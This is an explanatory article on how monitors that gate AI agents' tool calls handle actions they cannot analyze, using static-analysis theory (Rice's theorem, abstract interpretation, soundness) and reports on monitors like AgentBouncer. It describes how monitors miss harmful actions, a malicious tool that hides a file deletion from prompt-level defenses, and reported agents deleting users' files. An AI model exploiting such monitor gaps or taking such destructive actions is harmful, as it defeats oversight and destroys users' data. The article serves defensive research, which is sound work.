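# How Monitors of AI Agents Should Treat Actions They Cannot Analyze: Lessons from Static Analysis

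## Why some agent actions cannot be analyzed in advance

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool (such as a command shell, browser or payment service) and gives its arguments, and the software carries out the request. Some actions, such as deleting files or moving money, are irreversible, so developers add a check before the software carries out a request. An *action monitor* is a program that inspects a proposed action before it runs and returns a verdict. A *gate* is the part of the system that enforces the verdict by running, blocking or holding the action.

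Sometimes a monitor cannot predict an action's effects, and so cannot judge the action. The effects may depend on information the monitor lacks or take too long to compute, or predicting them may require answering a question that no program can answer in every case. Researchers in program analysis, the study of how to predict what programs do, have worked on the same problem for about fifty years.

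### Monitors and gates

Agent monitors descend from the reference monitor, an idea from computer security in the early 1970s. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent monitor works. When the agent proposes a tool call *t* in state *s*, the monitor suspends execution and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). A policy Π then maps *s′* to Allow or Block. If the result is Block, the system discards *s′* and returns feedback to the agent, which can try something else. If the result is Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state. The monitor therefore cannot apply its policy when it cannot compute Δ(*s*, *t*).

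Returning a verdict and enforcing it are separate jobs. In the architecture of *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), an adapter between the agent and its tools enforces the verdict, for example by not making the call. An adapter that only observes cannot stop a request, even if it sees the request beforehand. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) keeps the agent from bypassing the gate by having a separate connector hold the credentials for consequential actions and use them only with a current authorization. The gate can allow, hold, deny or *escalate* an action, which means holding it and passing the decision to another reviewer, human or automated.

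Commercial products already use such monitors. The coding agent Claude Code has an auto mode in which a classifier checks each tool call for destructive actions, such as mass file deletion, before the call runs (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic later made this mode the default on four subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

### Two kinds of analysis, two kinds of error

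*Static analysis* examines a program's text to work out what the program may do, without running it. *Dynamic analysis* observes the program as it runs. Testing is the familiar dynamic method, and Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, repeat the standard warning that tests can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none. A static analysis can cover every possible execution, but it has to approximate what the program does.

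An agent's monitor can make some use of both static and dynamic analysis. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) base their account of dynamic analysis on the monitor's record of everything the agent has done so far. In their example, a monitor blocks a refund because an earlier tool response gave the return status as "not shipped". They argue that static checks alone cannot suffice for agents, since tool outputs arrive one at a time and the environment may change mid-task. But the next action is not yet in the record, so a verdict on it before it runs is still a prediction, however good the record is.

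The prediction can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a harmless action that the monitor flags or blocks. A *miss* is a harmful action that it passes as harmless. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, measured both for a monitor of coding agents. Of 340 attacks, 10.59% succeeded with the monitor in place, compared with 99.41% without it. In runs without any attack, 0.25% of benign tool calls failed. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the setting. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, treat reducing misses, saving computing time and saving the user's time as competing goals that one can weigh only for a particular application.

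What counts as an error also depends on what the tool claims, as Smaragdakis argues about program analysis generally in *From Soundiness to Soundness*. A verifier that reports nothing has certified the program, while an empty report from a bug finder guarantees nothing. Gates tend to erase this difference, because letting an action run whenever the monitor reports nothing means treating the empty report as a certificate.

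### One task, three proposals

Suppose a user tells an agent to clear the build files, the by-products that a compiler leaves behind in a project. The agent might propose any of these:

- (a) `rm -r build/`
- (b) `rm -r "$OUT"`, where something earlier in the session set the variable `OUT`
- (c) `./clean.sh`, a script that the monitor has not read

The command `rm -r` deletes a directory and everything in it. The monitor can see both the command and its target in (a), so it has nearly all the information it needs. It lacks only the state of the file system, including which directory the shell is in and whether `build/` contains only what its name suggests. This missing information can matter. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows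 junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a directory entry that leads to a directory somewhere else.

In (b), the monitor knows what `rm` does but not which files it will act on. If `OUT` holds `build`, (b) does the same thing as (a). If `OUT` holds the path of the user's home directory, `rm` deletes that directory. If `OUT` is empty, `rm` reports an error and deletes nothing, but a small change to the command can make an empty variable destructive. The Linux updater for Valve's game platform Steam contained the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, and Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues trace how it wiped users' disks in 2015 in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*. When a user started the script from its own directory, `STEAMROOT` was empty and the line became `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete. Agents have had similar accidents. Tom's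 Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "fatal variable collision".

For (c), the monitor has only a file name, which guarantees little about what the file does. In an example from Joos and Pradel, the malicious tool `validate_patch` checks a software patch, as its description says, and then deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. Neither the call nor the output shows the deletion. Two defenses that read only the agent's prompt, calls and outputs let it through. A third prevented it only because it refused 31 of 39 benign tool calls, so the agent never reached the malicious one. AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, and it blocked the one that would have deleted the file. This is dynamic analysis, which here determined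 whether to allow a particular system call, a narrower question than whether the whole tool is safe to start.

### Rice's theorem

The monitor could open `clean.sh` and read it. It would then have to work out from the script's text what the script will do, which is the general problem of static analysis. In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved a limit on what such analysis can determine.

A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program does, so two programs with the same effects either both have it or both lack it. It is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem, in its usual modern form, is that for every non-trivial semantic property of programs in a general-purpose language, no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and always finish with a correct answer about whether the program has the property.

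The original theorem, in Rice (1953), *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, is about programs that list sets of numbers. If some listable sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every such program whether its set has that property. The theorem applies to file deletion if we number all possible file paths, start every script from the same state on an idealized machine with unlimited storage, and treat the paths each script deletes as the set it lists. Some of these sets contain a path outside `build/` and others don't, so no algorithm can decide for every script whether it deletes anything outside `build/`.

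The usual proof today works by reduction from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program *M* and input *w*, whether *M* eventually stops when it runs on *w*. Now suppose that a checker *D* could decide, for every script, whether the script deletes anything outside `build/`. Given any *M* and *w*, write this script *T*:

```
simulate M on input w     # the simulation touches no files
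delete /home
```

If *M* stops on *w*, *T* reaches its second line and deletes something outside `build/`. If *M* runs forever, *T* never reaches that line and deletes nothing. *D*'s answer about *T* is therefore also the answer to whether *M* stops. Writing *T* does not require running *M*, so *D* would solve the halting problem, which means *D* cannot exist.

The same argument applies to any non-trivial semantic property *P*, not only deletion. Consider a program that loops forever and has no effects. Assume that it lacks *P*; if it has *P*, use "not *P*" instead, since an algorithm for one is an algorithm for the other. Because *P* is non-trivial, some program *B* has it. Let *T* simulate *M* on *w* and then do whatever *B* does. If *M* stops, *T* has the same effects as *B* and so has *P*. If *M* never stops, *T* has no effects and lacks *P*. A set of lecture notes after Tom Reps, also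 titled *Static Program Analysis*, uses a similar construction to show that no algorithm can always tell even whether a variable ends every run with the same value.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. The behavior of a particular program may still be analyzable, as Rice noted in the paper: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

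The halting problem is the standard example of an undecidable question, but special methods can still solve it for a large set of machines. The Busy Beaver value S(5) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine, the standard minimal model of a computer, can take before it halts if it has five states and two symbols and starts on a blank tape. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) = 47,176,870. The proof settled whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and the proof assistant Coq checked it. Earlier in the project, the same collaboration wrote deciders, which *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes. Each decider recognizes a particular way of running forever and answers HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. One decider may easily settle a machine that another leaves UNKNOWN.

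Another response is to restrict the language, which Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) lists beside conservative approximation as one of two practical options. Requiring every program to stop is not enough. Rice observed that limiting the listing programs to primitive recursive functions, which always produce a value, brings no improvement, because such a program can stop on each input and still spread an endless search across all its inputs. A narrower language can make the question decidable. If a program is only a finite list of literal paths to delete, with no variables, loops or calls to other programs, reading the list always settles whether it names a path outside `build/`.

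Richer languages can have this advantage too. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing the text that flows between shell commands with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. An algorithm can always tell whether any text matches two such patterns at once. The paper applies this method to a faulty repair of the Steam bug. The repair searches for lines that begin with "desc", but the command supplying them prints "Description" with a capital letter, so no line can match and the repair never takes effect.

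The theorem also applies only to analyzers that always answer and are always right. An analyzer may instead over-approximate, describing everything a program can do and possibly some things it cannot, or it may sometimes answer "unknown".

### Three causes of failure

In the running example, the monitor cannot analyze (b) and (c) because it lacks information, not because of Rice's theorem. The value of `OUT` and the text of `clean.sh` both exist, but the monitor hasn't been given them. Once it has the value of `OUT`, (b) is no harder to analyze than (a). Xie and colleagues observe that a little extra information often has a dramatic effect, and can turn an undecidable problem into one that takes time proportional to the length of the program. Their example is the difference between working out a program's types from scratch and checking types that the programmer has written down.

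Some information, though, is unavailable before the action runs. Smaragdakis gives the example of a program whose text contains exactly one function named `foo`. A call to `foo` may still go elsewhere, because the program may load more code while it runs. Remote systems raise a similar difficulty. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* warns that receiving some events about a remote agent's internals does not make those internals controllable.

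An analysis can also fail because it runs out of time or memory, even when it has all the information it needs. Lazarek and colleagues count 83 explicit branching points in the Steam updater between the line that sets `STEAMROOT` and the line that deletes files. If each could go either way independently, there would be 2⁸³ paths, or about 10²⁵. Their analyzer, SaSh, simulates scripts with symbols in place of unknown values and looks first at branches that contain destructive commands. It found the bug in 4.8 seconds. In complete analyses of 119 correct scripts, SaSh finished 65% within a second and 92% within a minute, but three were still unfinished after an hour. A minute is acceptable for a developer who checks a script once, but it is a long wait for an agent if every tool call must be checked first.

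Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program, even with the complete text and no time limit. Strictly speaking, this applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle any question about a program that runs entirely inside it, but for realistic *n* the search is infeasible. In practice, then, undecidability looks the same to a monitor as running out of time, because in both cases the analysis has not finished by the deadline. A faster machine or a better search order may allow the analysis of a particular script to finish, but Rice's theorem guarantees that no such improvement will work for every script.

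### Unanalyzable by what, and for which property?

Whether an action can be analyzed depends on the analyzer. ShellCheck, the most widely used checker for shell scripts, looks for suspicious patterns in the text, and its current version warns about the Steam line. It gives the same warning, falsely, when the script first checks that `STEAMROOT` is not empty. It also misses the bug if the programmer moves the slash from the deleting line to the line that sets the variable. SaSh handles both variants correctly. Lazarek and colleagues found that SaSh identified 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 scripts, while ShellCheck identified 42.

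Whether an action can be analyzed depends on the property being checked as much as on the tool. Without the value of `OUT`, no monitor can determine which files (b) will delete. A monitor can still determine that (b) will not send the user's data over the network, because the standard `rm` does not do that, whatever `OUT` contains. Some questions about an action depend on intent rather than effects. The one bug that SaSh missed was in a script that deletes a directory the user has named. The deletion is easy to predict, but whether it is a mistake depends on what the script's developer intended.

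An action that a monitor cannot analyze may still be safe. Lazarek and colleagues note that "almost any script admits a dangerous execution" in a strange enough environment, so a tool that warned of every possibility would flag nearly every part of every program. The three scripts that SaSh could not analyze within an hour were correct. By contrast, `rm -rf /*`, which emptied the Steam users' disks, is about as easy to analyze as a shell command can be.

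## Sound analysis and over-approximation

Rice's theorem still allows an analyzer that always answers and never passes a program that can violate the policy, though it will raise some false alarms. Such an analyzer is *sound*. It relies on *over-approximation*, which means it computes a set of behaviors that includes everything the program can do, plus some things it can't, because this larger set is easier to describe than the exact one.

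### What soundness means

Let *B*(*p*) be the set of all behaviors of a program *p*, over every input and starting state, and let *A*(*p*) be the set of behaviors that an analyzer's result describes. The analyzer is sound if *B*(*p*) ⊆ *A*(*p*) for every program *p*.

A policy permits a set of behaviors *S*. If *A*(*p*) ⊆ *S*, then *B*(*p*) ⊆ *S*, so the program satisfies the policy on every run. If *A*(*p*) contains a behavior outside *S*, either the program can do it or the over-approximation added it. The analyzer cannot distinguish these cases, so it raises an alarm in both.

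Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An analyzer that describes every program as able to do anything is sound, but it never proves a program safe. A useful analyzer also needs precision, meaning that *A*(*p*) contains little beyond *B*(*p*).

The word "sound" causes confusion because people apply it to tools with opposite claims. Smaragdakis defines an analysis as sound if all its claims are true, and as complete if its claims include everything that is true. For tools whose claim is that the bugs they report are real, soundness means no false alarms. A type checker's claim is that the programs it accepts have no type errors, so soundness means that it misses no type errors.

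The same tool can also have both properties. A sound verifier certifies only programs that have no bugs. If we count each refusal to certify as a bug report, it reports every buggy program, which makes it a complete bug finder. Likewise, a bug finder that reports only real bugs is a complete verifier, because it passes every correct program, though it may pass incorrect ones too. The verifier's kind of soundness is the relevant one for an action monitor, because the gate runs whatever the monitor passes.

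### Running a program on descriptions

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced *abstract interpretation*, the standard method for building sound analyzers, in a 1977 paper of that name. The analyzer steps through the program much as a computer would, but works on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves.

The variable `OUT` from the running example holds one string in a real run, but the analysis gives it an *abstract value*, which describes a set of strings. Suppose the available abstract values are small sets such as {build}, some text patterns, and two special elements. *Top*, written ⊤, describes every string. *Bottom*, written ⊥, describes no string and marks code that no run can reach.

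For two of these values, we write *x* ⊑ *y* if *y* describes every string that *x* describes, so {build} ⊑ {build, tmp} ⊑ ⊤. Replacing a value with one higher in this order is always safe, but it loses information.

For each kind of command, the analyzer has a *transfer function*, a rule that turns a description of the state before the command into a description of the state after it. If a real state fits the first description, the state that the command produces must fit the second. The whole analysis is sound because any sequence of rules that each meet this condition also meets it.

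Consider a script that chooses between two directories:

```
if [ "$1" = test ]; then
  OUT=tmp
else
  OUT=build
fi
rm -r "$OUT"
```

Here `$1` is an argument that the user passes to the script. Its value isn't available during analysis, so the analyzer follows both branches and gets {tmp} from one and {build} from the other. Where the branches meet, it combines the two sets into their *join*, {build, tmp}, a description that covers both. The transfer function for `rm -r` then gives two possible effects, deleting `build` or deleting `tmp`. If the shell is in the project's directory and both names are ordinary directories there, both effects satisfy the policy "delete only inside the project", so the analyzer has proved that the command complies whichever branch runs.

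Without the first five lines, `OUT` comes from the environment, the set of variables that a script inherits from the program that started it. `OUT` could then hold any string, so the only sound abstract value is ⊤. The analyzer must treat `rm -r "$OUT"` as a command that could delete any path, so it cannot prove that the script follows the policy. Even if `OUT` holds `build` on every machine where the script runs, the analyzer raises the same alarm as it would if `OUT` held the user's home directory.

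The script can supply the missing information itself by testing the variable:

```
case "$OUT" in
  build|tmp) rm -r "$OUT" ;;
esac
```

The deletion now runs only if `OUT` is one of the two names. Inside that branch the analyzer can replace ⊤ with {build, tmp} and again prove that the policy holds.

Joins can also cause false alarms when the analyzer has all the information it needs. Suppose one branch sets `DIR` to `build` and `SUB` to `lib`, while the other sets `DIR` to `src` and `SUB` to `gen`. The script then deletes `"$DIR/$SUB"`. It can delete only `build/lib` or `src/gen`, both of which hold generated files. An analyzer that keeps a separate set of possible values for each variable does not record which values go together, so it also includes `src/lib` among the possible targets, where the programmer's own code might be. It could avoid this by following each branch separately to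 the end of the script, but every additional branch can double the number of cases.

Loops need one more device, because the analyzer does not know how many times they will run:

```
OUT=build
while [ -d "$OUT/old" ]; do
  OUT="$OUT/old"
done
rm -r "$OUT"
```

This script looks for a directory named `old` inside `build`, then for another `old` inside that one, and so on, and deletes the innermost. The first pass of the analysis gives {`build`}, the second gives {`build`, `build/old`}, the third adds `build/old/old`, and the set would keep growing forever. *Widening* stops the growth by jumping to a larger description. If the analyzer chooses "`build` followed by any number of `/old`", another pass adds nothing, so the description covers every possible run of the loop and the analyzer can prove that the script obeys the policy. A cruder widening to "anything that begins with `build`" would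 also be sound, but it would cause a false alarm because it includes `build/../../home`, which leads out of the project (`..` means the parent directory).

Widening guarantees that the analysis finishes even when the program might not. The script *T* from the proof of Rice's theorem deletes `/home` only if its simulation of *M* ends. A sound analyzer has to treat the deletion as possible and raise an alarm unless it can prove that the simulation runs forever. If *M* never stops, the alarm is false, but the analyzer has not certified an unsafe program as safe.

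### How ignorance becomes an alarm

A sound analyzer treats missing information, lack of time and undecidable questions in the same way, by moving up the order until its description is certain to cover the truth, if necessary as far as ⊤. In the loop above, the set after two passes leaves out the runs that go around more times, so it is not yet an over-approximation. An analyzer that runs out of time at that point must discard the set and return ⊤ to stay sound.

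Over-approximation can greatly reduce precision. Smaragdakis describes a "defensive" analysis of Java programs that gives a variable a set of possible values only when the set is guaranteed to be complete. It does not distinguish variables that can hold any value from variables whose possible values it cannot fully determine. On realistic programs, about 40% of the variables received a set, and the analysis could not rule out any value for the rest.

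How much precision the analysis loses to ⊤ depends on where ⊤ appears. For action (b), `rm -r "$OUT"`, the analyzer can determine the kind of effect but not its target, so the result is "delete, at any path", which still rules out network use. For action (c), the unread script `./clean.sh`, it can determine neither, so the only sound description is "any effect at all", which fails every policy that forbids anything.

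An alarm that comes from ⊤ gives a reviewer little to work with unless the analyzer also explains it. This problem came up at an October 2025 seminar, whose proceedings are *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues). One participant, Roberto Bagnara, suggested recording where each abstract value came from, so that users can see which input or widening step made the result imprecise. They could then add the missing fact and run the analysis again. For (b), the record would point to `OUT`.

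### Astrée and flight control software

Sound analysis can avoid almost all false alarms. The best-known demonstration comes from aviation. Astrée, an analyzer for C programs that a group in Paris began building in November 2001, looks for run-time errors such as division by zero, access beyond the end of an array, or a number too large for its type. In November 2003 it proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 has no such errors, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. Analyzing the program's 132,000 lines took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a PC. The group then extended Astrée to the control software of the A380, and Airbus used it there before the aircraft's first flight in 2005.

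According to École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analyzers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2007, first presented in 2003) describes how Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues achieved a lower rate. They began with an existing analyzer that raised 1,200 false alarms on the main program. To refine it, they used a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that its alarms were false and look for their causes. One imprecise rule often caused dozens or hundreds of alarms. Some fixes needed new kinds of abstract value, including "octagons", which record limits on the sum and difference of two variables. Octagons preserve some of the relationships between variables that are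 lost when the analyzer keeps a separate set of possible values for each one. The count fell to 11, and to 3 for some versions of the program.

This was possible because the programs are restricted. They never request new memory while running, no function calls itself, and pointers are used only to pass variables to functions. A tool generated most of the code from control engineers' diagrams, so every program repeats the same cycle of reading inputs, computing, writing outputs and waiting for the next clock tick. Users also gave the analyzer the ranges of some hardware inputs and the program's maximum running time. Even in avionics, programs whose parts run at the same time required an extension, AstréeA, which Miné and Delmas present. An agent's shell commands meet almost none of these conditions. The Linux kernel, by contrast, enforces similar restrictions on small programs that users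 load into it.

In *Astrée*, two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describe analyzing another control program, of about 200,000 lines. The first run took about six hours and raised 467 alarms. Many came from one piece of code on which Astrée widened too often. The engineers could not fix this themselves, so Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, which reduced the count to 327. The engineers then set Astrée to analyze part of an interpolation function separately for each value of one variable, and 11 alarms remained.

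At least one of the 11 alarms was real. The program checks that two hardware inputs are not too small, then reads them again and divides by their sum. The hardware can change the values between the two readings, so the sum can be zero despite the check. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

Users of Astrée have to investigate every alarm, because an alarm limits what Astrée guarantees about the rest of the program. Delmas and Souyris give the example of a write to position `i` of an array with four elements, where `i` may be anything from 0 to 10. The next line divides by a variable `x`, which is 1. Astrée warns about the write but not about the division, because after the write it considers only the runs in which `i` was within bounds. In a real run, an out-of-bounds write could set `x` to zero and make the division fail. Someone who dismisses the first alarm without checking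 it therefore loses the guarantee for everything after it. A monitor's guarantee about the rest of an agent's session would be lost in the same way if a reviewer overrode an alarm and the monitor analyzed later actions as if the violation could not have happened.

Ferrara and colleagues consider sound analysis indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems, but it has not spread far beyond them. Many companies elsewhere rely on shallow checks of a program's text.

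### Verifying the scripts in agent skills

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies abstract interpretation to AI agents. A *skill* is a package of written instructions for a task, often with scripts for the agent to run. In Metere's design, each skill has a manifest that declares its capabilities, such as accessing the network, reading files, or irreversibly changing them. The aim is to prove that the skill never uses an undeclared capability.

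For each script *p*, the analyzer computes a set *Ê*(*p*) that contains every effect the script can have, and checks that the manifest allows all of them. An effect pairs a capability with a description of its target. For example, if a Python script calls `open(path, 'w')`, the analyzer adds to *Ê*(*p*) an irreversible write whose target is the paths it has calculated for `path`. If a script uses a command that builds and runs new code, such as `eval`, the analyzer assigns ⊤ to the whole script. It also assigns ⊤ to any other program the script starts, unless the skill includes that program and the analyzer has already analyzed it. Under these rules, the analyzer assumes (c) could have any effect, but if `clean.sh` were part of the skill, (c) would have only the effects of `clean.sh`.

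The language model can also request tool calls directly, and analyzing the scripts does not predict those. Metere instead has the software that executes calls reject any call whose capability is not in the manifest. A further step searches all sequences of up to about 100 calls for changes that lack a matching entry in the audit log. A check during the session covers longer sequences.

Metere's main theorem is that a skill that passes all these steps uses only declared capabilities. The proof is a sketch, and it assumes that the script analyzer is sound, that the software running the agent is correct, and that this software intercepts every tool call. Metere's definition also counts every capability the model requests, even in calls that the software denies. The software can stop a call from running but cannot stop the model from requesting it, so the argument supports only a weaker theorem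 about effects that occur. The definition also compares kinds of capability but not their targets, so a skill that declares irreversible writes would satisfy it no matter which files it overwrote, although Metere's worked example does compare paths.

The released code is simpler than the method in the theorem. It finds effects by matching text patterns in Python, shell and JavaScript files. The soundness proof goes through a program's structure one construct at a time, which a pattern matcher does not do, so the proof does not apply to the released analyzer. The code passes 53 unit tests and includes one demonstration skill. The worked example instead uses established tools, the code scanner Semgrep and the logic solver Z3. There, the analysis finds that a script for summarizing web pages writes to a cache that its manifest does not mention, and Z3 finds no violation in sequences of up to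 100 calls. The released code has no solver and tries every sequence in turn, which Metere considers practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls.

Metere reports no test on a collection of harmless and malicious skills, so the rates of false alarms and misses are unknown. These rates matter because once a skill passes, the agent's software stops asking a human to approve the irreversible calls that its manifest allows.

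Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, did run such a test, on a similar analyzer named SkillFortify. Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes cannot exceed its declared capabilities "within the modelled domain". On 270 benign and 270 malicious skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms, and its reported accuracy implies that it missed 20 of the malicious ones. These misses do not necessarily contradict the theorem, since a skill can do harm with capabilities it has declared, or in ways the model leaves out. The test also gives little support to the more elaborate parts of the analysis, since tracking how information flows through a skill detected nothing that pattern matching alone had missed.

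Both analyzers need a declaration to check against, and many tools lack one. Bhardwaj notes that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has each tool describe its inputs and outputs but not the capabilities it needs.

### Soundness holds for a model

A soundness theorem is about a mathematical model of how programs run. The set *B*(*p*) in the definition contains the behaviors possible in that model, so the theorem does not cover behaviors the model leaves out.

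Astrée's proofs depend on such a model too. Delmas and Souyris had to replace the sine function with a statement that its result lies between −1 and 1, and they rewrote some functions in C and removed others. The proof holds if these substitutions and the declared input ranges are accurate. Airbus could check them because it had designed the system and knew its hardware.

A monitor for shell commands needs a much larger model. The model has to cover how the shell expands variables and finds the program a name refers to, how the file system works, including links and permissions, and what every command does with every option. Even action (a), `rm -r build/`, depends on these details. If the model treats a directory as containing only its own files, the analyzer can prove that (a) deletes nothing outside the project. But on a real disk, a mishandled junction inside `build/` could take the deletion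 outside the project, as in the loss of 48,000 files. The proof's conclusion would then be false, even though every step was valid, because the model was wrong about the disk.

The system can also change after the analysis. Metere acknowledges that someone may alter a file between the approval of a call and its execution. Barke and Murali point out that an agent can rewrite its plans, instructions and code as it works, so the program itself may change. Whenever the agent's software starts, Metere's design repeats the analysis and rejects any skill that no longer matches its proof. These checks do not cover a script that the agent edits later in the session.

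Policies have the same limitation as models of the system. In an example from Barke and Murali, a policy restricts when an agent may reply to an email, and the monitor records only reading and sending. An agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a permitted reply satisfies the policy, because the monitor does not record the leak. One remedy they suggest is to forbid everything the policy does not explicitly allow.

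An analyzer can apply the same principle to commands it has no rule for by giving them the effect ⊤. Treating them as having no effect would be unsound. But assigning ⊤ protects only against gaps the analyzer can detect. If its rule for `rm` ignores junctions, nothing triggers ⊤, and the analyzer certifies the command without raising an alarm.

Writing accurate rules for everything a program might call takes a great deal of work. In a talk that Ferrara and colleagues summarize, Patrick Cousot listed the lack of precise specifications for software libraries among the problems that static analysis has "never or hardly solved". Smaragdakis observes that proofs of soundness therefore usually cover a limited version of a programming language, without features such as `eval` or loading new code during a run. Real programs use those features, and an analyzer that gives them the effect ⊤ remains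 sound but may be able to prove very little. Developers therefore often ignore some of these features' effects instead.

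## Analyzers that are unsound by design

A monitor could assume that a script it has not read, such as (c), `./clean.sh`, has no effect and pass it, instead of giving it the effect ⊤. For (b), `rm -r "$OUT"`, it could assume that `OUT` holds an ordinary directory inside the project. Both choices are unsound. Monitors that match commands against a list of dangerous patterns make a similar choice whenever they pass a command that matches nothing. Developers of most widely used program analyzers also make them unsound on purpose, for good reasons.

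### The soundiness manifesto

Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and seven colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no realistic whole-program analyzer that avoids deliberately unsound choices. A whole-program analyzer follows data through all parts of a program at once, whereas a type checker can examine one part at a time. Astrée is a narrow exception, because the flight control programs it verified avoid most of the features of C that are hard to analyze.

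Giving hard features the effect ⊤ costs speed as well as precision, because an analyzer stays fast by keeping its sets of possibilities small. Developers therefore over-approximate most of the language and ignore some or all effects of a few features. For example, many analyzers of JavaScript pretend that `eval` does nothing unless they can work out in advance what code it will run. Livshits and colleagues call such an analysis *soundy*, meaning that it is sound for most of a language and deliberately unsound for a known list of hard features. Their examples include:

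| Language | Features that analyzers often ignore | What the analysis can lose |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | `setjmp`/`longjmp` (jumps out of several functions at once), pointer arithmetic, pointers made from other values | Changes to the program's memory |
| Java and C# | Reflection (finding and calling code by name during a run) | Much of the program's code |
| Java and C# | Calls to native code, written in another language | Side effects of that code |
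| JavaScript | `eval` and loading new code during a run | Code that runs |
| JavaScript | Data passed through the web page | Flows of data |

These features are common. Few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, and an analyzer that ignores reflection may leave most of a large Java program unexamined. Livshits and colleagues accept the unsoundness but object to how little researchers say about it. A typical paper on Java mentions that its analysis handles reflection "as in past work" and assumes, without saying so, that the program loads no new code. Livshits and colleagues ask researchers to name the features they skip and to measure the consequences, at least by comparing an analysis's results with what programs do when they run. A claim to be "sound modulo eval" means little if the analyzed programs rely on `eval`.

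One objection to the word "soundy" is that it has no fixed meaning, because its definition refers to features that experts recognize as hard, and these vary by language and tool. Galois' *Sources of Unsoundness*, part of the documentation of the analyzer cclyzer++, describes the tool as soundy and lists its known gaps, as the manifesto recommends. One gap arises when cclyzer++ assigns several types to the same block of memory and overlooks that the resulting pieces may overlap. This gap comes from the tool's own algorithm and isn't in the manifesto's table. A user therefore can't tell from the word "soundy" alone what a pass guarantees. A claim such as "sound for programs that never call `eval`" states the guarantee precisely enough that someone could prove or refute it. Making an analysis's assumptions explicit is still difficult, and one working group at the October 2025 seminar that Ferrara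 and colleagues report listed it among the open problems.

### Clousot's assumptions

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz measured how often Clousot's unsound assumptions are false. Clousot, a commercial analyzer for Microsoft's .NET platform, uses abstract interpretation. It examines one method (a function that belongs to a class) at a time, so it has to make assumptions about the rest of the program.

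In one example, a method receives two arrays, `a` and `b`. It writes 0 at the start of `a`, writes 1 at the start of `b`, and then asserts that `a` still starts with 0. The assertion fails if the caller passes the same array twice. Clousot assumes that the arrays are different and gives no warning. It also ignores most integer overflows and assumes that the code for handling exceptions never runs.

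The researchers added ten kinds of unsound assumption to six open-source projects as explicit checks, then ran the projects' tests to see which checks failed. Of 978 methods, 326 (33%) needed no unsound assumption, though many of these only read or set a value. The tests ran 396 of the other 652 methods, and in 55 of those 396 (14%), at least one assumption was false. Across projects, the rate ranged from 2% to 26%.

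A false assumption does not always hide a bug. The researchers inspected all 70 places where an assumption had failed and considered every path through the surrounding method, including paths the tests had not taken. They found no error that Clousot had missed because of an unsound assumption. In a password-hashing library, for instance, arithmetic overflowed more than 100 million times, always in the same loop. The programmers had turned off overflow errors there, which suggests they expected the overflows.

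This is good evidence that the false assumptions were harmless in these six projects, but it doesn't show that unsoundness is harmless in general. All the tests passed, so the developers had already fixed any errors that those tests could reveal. Another 256 methods with unsound assumptions never ran. The checks also left out reflection and native code, two of the main items on the manifesto's list.

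### Missing methods in Android apps

Unsoundness can have larger effects when it determines which code the analyzer examines. Many analyzers begin by building a *call graph*, a map of which methods can call which others. If a method is missing from the graph, the analyzer ignores that method and everything the program reaches only through it.

In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) measured how much code analyzers miss this way. They ran 13 analysis tools, in 25 configurations, on 1,000 randomly chosen Android apps from 2023, with a limit of one hour per app. They also ran each app for five minutes with random inputs and logged every method that executed. If a method executed but was absent from a tool's graph, the tool had certainly missed it. The reverse comparison, looking for methods in the graph that did not execute, is less reliable because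 those methods might run another time (*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, 2026).

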